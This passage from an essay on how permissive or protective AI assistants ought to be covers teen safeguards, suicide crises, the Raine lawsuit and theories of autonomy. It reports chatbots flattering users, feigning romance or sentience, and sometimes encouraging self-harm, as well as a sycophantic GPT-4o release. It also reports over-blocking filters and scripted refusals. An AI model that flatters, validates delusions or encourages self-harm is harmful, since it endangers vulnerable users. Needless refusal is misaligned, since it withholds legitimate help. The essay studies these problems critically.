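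The institute also created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and had testers pose as teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI objected that alerts only start working about three hours after accounts are linked, and that much of the testing was done too early. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked longer, but it doesn't say how many. The test is therefore good evidence that parents can't rely on alerts on the first day, but weaker evidence that they can't rely on them later.

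To test ChatGPT's age prediction, the testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on topics such as locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even after they said they were 13 and it acknowledged this. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test may have been too short to see a switch. But two weeks is a long time to wait when a child has stated their age, and the testers saw no sign of the extra protection that OpenAI said users get in the meantime.

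Other disputes are about values more than facts. Parents can set Study Hours, but a teenager can leave Study Mode by deleting one word. In the test, ChatGPT then completed every assignment. The institute counts this as a failure, while OpenAI says it chose the flexibility after consulting teenagers and education experts. A default that pupils can leave is a weak way to make them do their own homework, but it gives a 17-year-old some responsibility for their work.

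The institute tested only from the San Francisco area and didn't measure how well its reviewers agreed. Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), although that gives it little reason to exaggerate OpenAI's failures. Common Sense Media had earlier found that Claude, Gemini and Meta AI also missed warning signs on teen accounts.

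### Character.AI and the law

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, eventually chose a much stricter rule. In 2024, a Florida mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death, KPUG reports. Families in Texas also sued that year, alleging, among other things, that a chatbot had told a 17-year-old it could understand why children kill parents who limit their screen time.

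In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them in late November, though minors could still make stories and videos. In January 2026, the company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle the Florida case and several others, so no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

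A ban is easier to enforce than a promise that a character will behave well, and it removes the risk of attachment. But it treats a 17-year-old who writes fantasy stories with a chatbot the same as a lonely 13-year-old.

Several laws now apply to chatbots and minors:

- **California.** Since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots have needed a procedure for users who mention suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.
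- **New York.** Since November 2025, companies have had to remind users of AI companions, whatever their age, that they are not talking to a person.
- **Australia.** Since March 2026, industry codes have required age checks on some chatbots that can produce sexual content or encourage self-harm.
- **European Union.** Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age to distort their behaviour in seriously harmful ways.

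The California law's extra duties apply only when the company knows that the user is a minor, so a permissive service that doesn't ask users' ages may have fewer duties to children than one that does. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he feared it could ban minors from using chatbots entirely.

### What protection costs

Strict filters can keep useful information from teenagers while giving them little additional protection. In a 2002 *JAMA* study, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues found that moving web filters from their mildest to their strictest settings increased the share of pornographic sites blocked from 87 to 91 percent, and the share of health information sites blocked from 1.4 to 24 percent. Even the mildest settings blocked about a tenth of the health sites that came up in searches for terms such as "safe sex" or "gay".

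An assistant can understand a question far better than those filters could. But its developer still has a reason to block too much, because a family may sue over a harmful answer, while a teenager who got no answer about contraception is unlikely to sue.

Alerts to parents can also be dangerous. One character in the institute's test was a suicidal 14-year-old with an abusive father. She told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, and she did need help from an adult. But if her father was the linked parent, a working alert would have gone to the person she feared.

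Teenagers can refuse to link their account to a parent's, or unlink it later. This protects some of them from their parents and lets others avoid help they need. OpenAI says parents can't read the conversations, which seems a sensible compromise.

Having to prove their age also burdens adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adult subscribers who were put in the teen version, some of whom said they would rather cancel than send a selfie. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the mistake is. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them.

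Smaller companies may be less careful. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) warns that they might be tempted to use such data for advertising, and quotes the European Data Protection Board's standard that age checks must be "the least intrusive possible". Estimating age spares most people from showing a document, but the company has to analyse what they talk about and when. The institute would go further and have OpenAI treat all users as underage until they prove they are adults. That would catch nearly all the minors whom age estimation misses, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to identify themselves or accept an assistant meant for teenagers.

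### Respecting a 16-year-old

The institute couldn't detect any difference between how ChatGPT treated a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Its own recommendation to keep all under-18s off ChatGPT also makes no distinction between those ages. Neither approach fits the convention's idea of evolving capacities.

A 16-year-old can probably reason about facts nearly as well as an adult, so an assistant has little reason to withhold information about health, sexuality or abuse. It could protect teenagers better by explaining things clearly. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, answers to the same mental health prompts became shorter but harder to read, with the reading level rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

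Limits are easier to justify where self-restraint matters more than understanding. An assistant can refuse to play a 16-year-old's boyfriend, or suggest stopping after three hours, without keeping the teenager from learning anything. It should be open about these limits and the reasons for them, so that they can object.

Lord Fraser's advice to doctors is also a good model for confidentiality. An assistant could encourage a 16-year-old to talk to an adult they trust without contacting that adult itself. If the company makes exceptions for serious danger, it should explain them in advance and let the teenager choose someone other than a parent to receive any alert.

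Suppose the person making the savings request is 16, and the savings are $400 from a summer job. Losing the money would hurt, but it would hardly limit their future options, and people learn to handle money partly by making mistakes. The assistant should explain the signs of fraud, ask whether the teenager has met the recipient, and suggest showing the messages to an adult. If the teenager still wants to send the money, the case for refusing is not much stronger than it would be with an adult.

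The stranger may be a greater danger than the loss of $400, because someone who courts a 16-year-old online may next ask for intimate photographs. The teenager could not reliably get those back, so here Feinberg's argument supports a firm refusal to help, even if the teenager insists. An assistant with no information about the user's age cannot make this distinction.

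## What changes when the user is in crisis?

A crisis can impair an adult's judgement for hours or days, whereas a 16-year-old's judgement takes years to mature. Someone whose marriage ended this morning, or who is at the height of a manic episode, may ask an assistant for something they would never have wanted last week. A permissive assistant treats that request like one made last week, because it goes by what the user is asking for now.

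The most serious case is a user who is thinking about suicide. (In the United States, anyone can call or text 988 at any hour to reach a crisis line, and many other countries have similar services.) Even makers of permissive models may treat this case as an exception. When Teknium and colleagues tested Hermes 4, they gave credit for refusals in three categories, including suicide and self-harm. But withholding dangerous information is only a small part of responding well to a suicidal user, who may not ask for anything dangerous.

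### How long a crisis lasts

The case for stepping in depends heavily on whether the wish to die passes, and for many people it does. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* reports that only a third of people who contemplate suicide make an attempt. People in both groups can have reasons for dying and reasons for staying alive at the same time. In *Correlates of Process of Suicide Attempt and Perception of Its Prevention*, more participants described a short interval between the decision and the attempt than a long one, and more were unprepared than prepared.

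Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, although their risk stays above average for years. This is probably the best reason to think that helping someone through a single crisis can give them decades of life. It isn't proof, because people who survive may have been more ambivalent about dying than those who died.

A short crisis can also be part of a much longer illness. *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a German study, included 130 young people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. For 66 percent of them, the thoughts had persisted for more than a year. The median duration was two years, with three episodes each lasting days or weeks.

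All these figures rely on people's memories of a terrible time, and the timing is often hard to establish. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* (Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2015) examined the records of 2,818 people who received emergency care in Japan after a suicide attempt. For about a fifth of them (544), nobody had identified when the suicidal thoughts began.

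The findings are compatible because suicidal thoughts can return for years, while the interval between deciding and acting is short. A delay can help during that interval but does little about the recurring thoughts, for which people need treatment and company.

### What a delay can justify

The evidence on suicidal crises supports soft paternalism in roughly this way:

1. Many people who want to die are ambivalent, and the wish often weakens.
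2. Death is irreversible, but a delay is not.
3. If others slow the person down, someone whose wish passes keeps their life, and someone whose wish lasts loses some time.
4. So a delay is justified even when nobody knows which of the two the person is.

The argument doesn't depend on the person lacking decision-making capacity. It would apply even to someone with perfect judgement, as long as others couldn't tell that they had it. For the same reason, it justifies only a delay, not taking over the person's decisions for the next month.

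Grief, fear and despair are common, and most people who feel them can still understand, appreciate and reason about their situation. The capacity to decide also depends on the decision, so a user with suicidal thoughts may be able to write to their landlord, turn down a medicine that makes them drowsy, or choose which friend to confide in. An assistant that became guarded about all such decisions would penalise the user for being honest about those thoughts.

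### How many users are in crisis

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The table converts its weekly percentages into numbers per million users.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Per million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 |
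| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 |

Some users appear in more than one row. The figures cover a single week, so the share of people who have such a conversation over a year must be higher. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its measurement methods change, and its May 2026 updates contain no new estimates.

Conversations with users in crisis are rare, which makes them hard to detect accurately, and OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of them.

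OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations of each kind. An updated version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in 91 percent of the conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the version released in August. In conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, the rate rose from 27 to 92 percent. OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the automated grading, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But outside clinicians also preferred the new model, and counted 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from it than from the older GPT-4o.

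The August model was capable, and OpenAI had many guardrails, yet the model handled only 27 percent of the hard conversations about psychosis and mania well until OpenAI trained it specifically for them. A developer who leaves such training out of a permissive assistant should not expect good responses by default.

Clinicians also disagree somewhat about what a good response is. Those who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. A company that trains a model on their advice still has to choose which experts to follow when they disagree.

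### When a chatbot joins in a delusion

A delusion is a belief that doesn't change in the face of contrary evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studies how chatbots respond to such beliefs in real conversations. It uses the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from using a chatbot. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o and some with GPT-5.

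The researchers defined 28 labels for user and chatbot behaviors and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. In a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9 percent of the time. Two of the researchers also checked by hand every message the model marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts.

More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5 percent, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others, although this may be partly because the most attached users write the most.

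The chatbot responded inconsistently to users in crisis. Of its replies to 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, 66 percent acknowledged the user's feelings, 56 percent discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help, and about 10 percent encouraged or assisted self-harm. Of its replies to 82 messages about violence towards others, only 17 percent discouraged violence. The paper gives both 17 and 33 percent for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, so that rate is uncertain.

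These 19 people came forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The study therefore can't show how common such delusional spirals are or whether the chatbot started them, but it does show how the conversations unfolded. The chatbots mostly failed by agreeing, which a count of refusals would not reveal. When a user believes they have discovered faster-than-light travel, a neutral-sounding offer to help develop the theory supports the delusion.

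Other evidence is mixed. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier test, also led by Moore, in which models acting as therapists expressed stigma towards people with mental illness and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. They also cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more with a purpose-built AI chatbot than people on a waiting list did. In one survey, 24 percent of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. A rule against assistants ever discussing the subject would deprive many of them of something useful.

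### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known court case concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

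The allegation concerns a pattern of replies that could each sound supportive but, over months, draw a person away from everyone else. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. It also said that some content had got through because an automated filter underestimated how serious it was.

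OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. Both sides' accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then continue the same conversation.

OpenAI has also argued in the litigation that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI could be strictly liable for a defect in it, even if the company took reasonable care. The families argue that OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and that this design choice is a defect. If a court agrees, an assistant's default warmth could make its developer liable.

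A court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated the Raine case with similar suits. In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more cases, and Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. By December 1, 33 cases had been coordinated. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). No court has yet decided whether the Raines' allegations are true.

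The newest of the 33 cases concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal reports an allegation that ChatGPT helped him with a practical task after he said the task was connected with his death. The task would have been harmless for almost anyone else. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published three weeks after he died, OpenAI describes training its models to notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. The company reports 50 percent better performance in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but not how often the model still fails.

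### The harm of doing too much

A company facing such lawsuits has every reason to intervene at the slightest sign of trouble. That can hurt people too.

Scripted replies are the mildest problem. A user who has just told someone about their suicidal thoughts for the first time, and gets a standard paragraph with a phone number, may reasonably conclude that the conversation is over. Moore and colleagues note that talking about such thoughts can benefit patients and improve their outcomes, as long as the other party doesn't indulge the fantasy. A crisis number is worth giving, but it works better when the conversation continues. Counting how often an assistant names a hotline, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did, is therefore an incomplete test of how well it responds.

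Heavier measures can discourage people from speaking up. Some patients hide suicidal thoughts from their therapists because they fear being hospitalized against their will. Users who learn that certain words trigger an alert can likewise avoid those words or stop talking altogether. The assistant then loses its chance to help them, and the detector misses the people it was built to find. This effect is hard to measure because people who keep quiet leave no record.

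Police contact is even riskier. Officers can frighten or humiliate someone who was in no immediate danger, and a visit can turn violent. In some countries, attempting suicide is still a crime. Even a private alert reveals something the user may have had good reason to hide from an employer, a spouse or a violent parent. Because the condition is so rare, many of the people harmed will have been flagged by mistake, including novelists and users who were describing how they felt ten years ago.

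The case for intervening is stronger when a user endangers other people, because the user has no right to put them at risk. According to Edelson PC, lawsuits over a shooting allege that OpenAI did nothing when the shooter opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly. A company can, without contradiction, set a lower threshold for contacting the police when a user endangers others than when the user endangers only themselves.

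### Four ways to respond

An assistant can respond to a user in crisis in four basic ways. Each depends on assumptions that may turn out to be false.

| Response | What it assumes about the user | What else it assumes | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | The request is informed, voluntary and settled | Nobody else needs to know | The assistant helps with something irreversible during a crisis that would have passed |
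| Refuse | No reason the user could give would make the request safe | The user will find better help elsewhere | The user is alone with the problem |
| Stay and talk | The user is ambivalent and can still think | The assistant will keep its judgement through a long conversation | The assistant starts to agree, or takes the place of other people |
| Alert someone | The user can't safely decide alone whether to get help | The alarm is correct and the other person will be kind | The user loses their privacy and stops confiding |

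Complying with a request that could contribute to a death rests on the most doubtful assumption, that the user's wish to die is settled, because suicidal people are often ambivalent about dying. Complying is the right response to most other requests from the same person. Refusing to give dangerous details makes sense, but refusing to talk at all assumes that the user has somewhere better to go at that hour, and they may have opened the app because they don't.

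An assistant can also combine these responses by declining to give dangerous details, saying so plainly, asking what has happened, and encouraging the user to contact someone they trust. This seems the best general approach, since it delays the irreversible step and leaves nearly everything else to the user. Its weakness is that it assumes the assistant will stay reliable in long conversations, where the chatbots in the study by Moore and colleagues did badly. In October 2025, OpenAI reported more than 95 percent reliability in difficult long conversations. That is a large improvement if it holds in ordinary use, but with so many users, the remaining failures would still affect many people.

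Better memory might help, though users would lose some privacy. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations that contained serious warning signs, and keeps them for a limited time. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, so some contain mistakes. A wrong note about a user's state of mind could make the assistant treat them warily without their knowing why.

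### Which wish to follow

Deference means doing what a person says they want because they say it. A person in crisis may want the opposite of what they said they wanted when they were well, so deference alone doesn't determine what to do. A permissive assistant follows the latest message, and so ranks the present wish above the earlier one.

In medicine, advance directives give the earlier wish some weight. A person who has capacity records how others should treat them if they lose it. The Mental Capacity Act, for instance, lets adults in England and Wales refuse particular treatments in advance, and withdraw the refusal while they still have capacity. Some people with recurring mental illness want to go further by requesting treatment that they expect to reject when they are ill. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them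 to ignore his orders until they had passed the Sirens.

There is good reason to follow the earlier wish if the person knows from experience how their illness goes and wrote the directive calmly, in line with long-held values. There is also reason to follow the later wish, because people change their minds for good reasons and cannot foresee everything when they write a directive. Much depends on whether the person still has the capacity to decide. If they have lost it, following the directive respects their earlier judgement, but if they still have it, enforcing the directive overrides a competent adult. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because he thought freedom could not include the freedom to give it up for good, and similar reasoning counts against a directive that its author can never revoke.

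ChatGPT has had a feature somewhat like an advance directive since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can name another adult, who must accept the role. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no details of the chat.

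This avoids several harms of heavy intervention, because the user chooses the person in advance, gets a warning, and keeps the conversation private. OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour. That may be too slow for the shortest crises, but it could help in an episode that lasts days.

Users can remove their contact at any time, so the arrangement doesn't bind them as the ropes bound Ulysses. Someone in crisis could cancel it just before the contact would be alerted. Delaying removal by a day would prevent that, but it would also leave a user exposed if their contact had become violent or controlling. OpenAI's choice to follow the user's current wish seems reasonable for a feature that reveals their state of mind to somebody else.

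A mild form of self-binding would suit the savings request. Suppose the user has bipolar disorder and has given away money in earlier manic episodes. When well, they told the assistant that if they ever tried to send a large sum late at night, it should remind them of this instruction and wait until morning. At 3 a.m. one night, they ask for a message sending all their savings to someone they met online four days ago. An assistant that writes it immediately follows the user's current wish but ignores the instruction they gave for this situation. Waiting would delay a genuine gift by a few hours, and the user, not the company, would have set the rule. A permissive developer who wants people to govern their own lives has good reason to offer this option, even though the assistant would sometimes have to refuse a direct request.

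## Can doing what someone asks count as respecting them?

A user who leaves instructions for their next manic episode has told the assistant which of two conflicting wishes to follow. Most users only type a request, and a permissive assistant carries it out, assuming that they want what they asked for and that doing it respects them. Either assumption can be wrong. A wish can come more from someone else's scheming than from the person's own judgement, and an assistant can do exactly what people want without respecting them.

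### When is a wish a person's own?

In an influential 1971 account, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people's desires about their own desires show which ones they endorse. Imagine two people addicted to the same drug. One hates the craving and wants to resist it, while the other is glad to have it. Both take the drug, but only the contented addict acts on a desire they want to act on. The recovering gambler is like the reluctant addict. When they ask for help placing a bet, an assistant that considers only the request helps them act on a craving they are trying to overcome.

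Frankfurt's test can be too easy to pass, because a skilled criminal also manipulates the victim's deeper desires. After months of affectionate messages, the victim of a romance fraud may be proud of their devotion and glad to be someone who would give everything for love.

John Christman's historical test handles this case better. Roughly, a desire is a person's own only if they would not disown it after reflecting clearly on how they came to have it. A victim who learned that a criminal had scripted the courtship would surely disown the wish to send the money. The user with a real fiancé could look back over four years and want to send it just as much. The test is limited, though, because people acquire submissive values through the same upbringing that gives them all their other values, as Garnett argues in *Ghost-Written Lives*. A woman whose parents taught her to put her husband first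 may approve of those lessons when she looks back on them.

Joseph Raz, the critic of neutrality, was more concerned with whole lives than with single wishes. He held that an autonomous life requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. To illustrate the need for options, he described a person who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive, and who can choose only when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch an itch. The person can make such choices all day without leading an autonomous life. The fraud victim may have plenty of ability and options, but lacks independence because somebody is manipulating them.

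Relational accounts of autonomy give other people a larger role. Some supporters think people need good relationships to develop trust in their own judgement. Marina Oshana goes further and holds that nobody under another person's control is autonomous, however contented they are. On either view, a criminal who persuades a victim to stop confiding in friends damages the victim's autonomy.

People also adjust their wishes to what they think they can get, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had a life of misfortune and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone more fortunate. Suppose a woman who has cared for her disabled brother for ten years asks an assistant to fit her hospital appointment around his meals.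 She is entitled to respite care, but it doesn't occur to her to ask about it. Even an excellent timetable would give her what she asked for but leave her as badly off as before.

### The risk of expecting too much

Every condition that a choice must meet to count as autonomous gives somebody a reason to disregard what a person says. Isaiah Berlin warned that people who claim to know what someone's "real" self wants may feel free to ignore or bully the actual person in its name. Most people's wishes owe something to their upbringing, to advertising or to a shortage of better options, so an assistant that insisted on full autonomy before helping would hardly help anyone. It would also be hardest on people with the fewest options, such as the carer, who would be refused her timetable because she already has too little help.

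Garnett argues that if autonomy means government by a person's true self, no wish is ruled out by its content, because almost any value can be central to who somebody is. Some philosophers therefore exclude wishes that rest on false values, such as the idea that women matter less than men. But Garnett thinks they then have to explain why holding a false value is a failure to govern oneself rather than just a mistake.

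Using one standard for respecting a decision and another for commenting on it avoids much of this trouble. Others should respect a person's decision if the person has the ordinary capacity to make it, which the law presumes. The more demanding tests are better guides to what an assistant could usefully mention. The assistant would give the carer her timetable and add a sentence about respite care. It could also turn Christman's test into a question for the user, instead of guessing what their real self wants: "Would you still want to send this if the photographs turned out to be of someone else?"

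### What respect adds to compliance

Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or abilities, and people can earn or lose it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act, and everyone has an equal claim to it. Altman appeals for recognition respect with his principle of treating adults like adults.

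An assistant can show a user recognition respect while telling them that their novel is dull. If it praises the novel to keep them happy, it offers false esteem and treats them as someone to soothe, even though they can hear criticism and decide what to do about it.

A doctor who merely weighs a competent patient's refusal against the benefits of surgery fails to respect him, even if she then decides not to operate. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, explains why by comparing two patients who need a feeding tube and refuse the operation. Bob understands the risks and benefits, while Carl is confused about where he is and believes in conspiracies involving his doctor. Even if the doctor doesn't operate in either case because the patient doesn't want it, Bob's refusal plays a different role in the decision than Carl's does.

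- Bob's refusal is *structurally decisive*. It works like an order that only he can give, and it takes the question of what would be good for him off the doctor's agenda.
- Carl's refusal is *substantially decisive*. The person deciding for him asks what would be best for him, and concludes that operating against his will would do more harm than good.

Developers can likewise have different reasons for making an assistant comply. One might treat the user's request as settling the matter, another might think users are generally happier when they get their way, and a third might have noticed that people cancel their subscriptions after a refusal. All three assistants write the message about the savings, but only the first developer gives the user's decision the authority that Groll has in mind.

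That authority doesn't entitle Bob to an operation, but on one account Groll considers, he can insist that a surgeon not refuse one solely for his own good. If that account is right, users of an assistant have a similar claim against the company that runs it, which is a substantial point in favour of permissive design.

Authority is only part of the explanation, however. In another of Groll's examples, a company owner called Eleanor bans trans fats from the staff canteen for her employees' good, although they all oppose the ban. Zella introduces the same ban because her employees ask for it and she agrees that it would be good for them. Neither owner treats her employees' wishes as orders, but Zella seems to do nothing wrong. Groll argues that this is because Eleanor acts as a check on judgement she considers poor, while Zella doesn't. Groll leaves open why acting as a check is wrong when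 the other person really is about to make a mistake.

### The deferential wife

The best-known example of excessive deference comes from *Servility and self-respect* (Hill, 2012), first published in 1973. Hill imagines a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, entertains his guests and moves to a new city for his career. She is happy and proud to serve him and, in the description Garnett quotes, "tends not to form her own interests, values, and ideals". Hill argues that her servility is objectionable even if she sacrifices only her own interests, because a servile person fails to understand or value their own moral rights and so lacks self-respect.

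A permissive assistant resembles this wife in some ways, but Hill's complaint is hard to apply to it, because an assistant can't undervalue its rights if it has none. The effect on the husband is more relevant. When he asks whether he should take a new job, his wife agrees only because he wants it, so he has lost a second opinion and may not have noticed.

A good secretary also defers to an employer, but points out problems. If a letter's recipient resigned last week, the secretary types the letter as dictated, mentions the resignation, and lets the employer decide whether to send it. A permissive assistant can work the same way, since it can refuse nothing and still be frank. The comparison is an objection only to the stricter design that removes warnings along with refusals, which would type the letter without mentioning the resignation.

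### Who does the respecting?

Recognition respect involves taking a person into account when deciding what to do, and Groll's cases depend on people's reasons for acting. A vending machine has no reasons, and nobody feels respected when it drops a chocolate bar at the press of a button. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have reasons or views. Researchers have measured leanings in models' answers, but these don't settle the question, because a set of scales can also lean without having reasons or views.

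A friend who thinks a plan is foolish and helps anyway sets aside their own opinion. If an assistant has no opinion to set aside, its compliance means less. But its designers can still respect its users, just as people may build a wheelchair ramp out of respect for those who need it. Designers never meet most of their users, so their respect has to take the form of a general policy, like that of a library that lends any book without asking why the reader wants it. This is an attractive way to think about permissive design.

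A company may have its assistant do what users ask out of respect or out of indifference, and users can't tell which from the message they receive. The company's other choices are better evidence. A company that respects its users will tell them what the assistant's defaults are, let the gambler choose to have the assistant raise objections, and train the assistant to be honest even when flattery would keep more customers.

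### What should an assistant follow?

Even a developer who wants only to serve the user has to decide what that means. Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, and they lead to different answers to the savings request.

| What the assistant follows | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what the user typed | Writes a message sending every penny | "All my savings" may include tomorrow's rent, which the user forgot |
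| Intentions: what the user meant | Checks whether "all" includes the rent, then writes the message | The user may mean it wholeheartedly and be wrong about who will get the money |
| Revealed preferences: what the user's behaviour suggests they want | Helps more readily if the user has already sent this person money three times | Payments to a criminal count as evidence that the user wants to make another |
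| Informed preferences: what the user would want if they were rational and knew the facts | Helps if the recipient is genuine | The assistant doesn't know whether the recipient is genuine |
| Interests: what is objectively good for the user | Urges the user to keep a reserve, or refuses | The user may care more about devotion than about security |

Hardly anyone wants an assistant that follows instructions purely literally. Gabriel cites King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly for points without finishing the race. A sensible permissive assistant would follow the user's intentions instead.

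Companies have often trained assistants on something closer to revealed preferences, such as which answers people choose or click on. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that this isn't enough, because preferences can be misinformed, harmful, or shaped by the limited options people have. Gabriel adds that some preferences concern how other people should live, and that counting these automatically could restrict those people's freedom.

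Acting on a user's informed preferences seems closer to respect, since the standard is still what the user would want. But the assistant would have to guess what an imaginary, better-informed user wants and put that guess above the real user's request, which is what Berlin feared. It can avoid guessing by giving the user the missing information and letting them say what they want. Even a fully informed person, though, could still want to hurt someone.

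Interests are a poor basis for overruling somebody, even though people broadly agree on many of them, including health, security and friendship. Gabriel prefers to align AI with moral principles, which can let people direct it within limits, as Mill's harm principle does.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences can be the target at all. People construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and these change. Someone may learn to love opera by deliberately going to it, or come to want less because life has disappointed them. No amount of extra information shows whether the assistant should serve the earlier preference or the later one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and suggest four:

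- It doesn't presume to be certain what a person wants.
- It recognises that some options are hard to compare, helps the person make an informed choice, and doesn't pretend to know which option is best.
- It understands that a person's values can matter more than their immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, and might refuse a request to harm them directly.

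For the savings request, such an assistant would explain the signs of fraud without claiming to know whether love is worth the risk. The proposal doesn't end the disagreement about values, because some people think a good assistant is like a butler who never comments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and think society will have to settle the standards together.

### When the assistant shapes the wish

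All these targets are easier to defend if the user's wishes exist before the assistant responds to them. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, that had learned from users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

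A new reward signal was probably part of the cause. During this stage of training, a model receives a score for each answer and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". But the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it because of their approval, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. OpenAI had followed what users seemed to prefer, both in training the model and in releasing it, and ended up with an assistant it thought was bad for them.

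Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured what such flattery does to people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. In 51 percent of cases, on average, the models told the writer they were not at fault. The votes probably reflect American norms, and the models are now old.

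Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about an invented dispute, imagined themselves in it, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a quarrel from their own lives with an assistant that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much difference the sycophantic replies made, in points on a seven-point scale.

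| | Invented dispute | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| How willing they were to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

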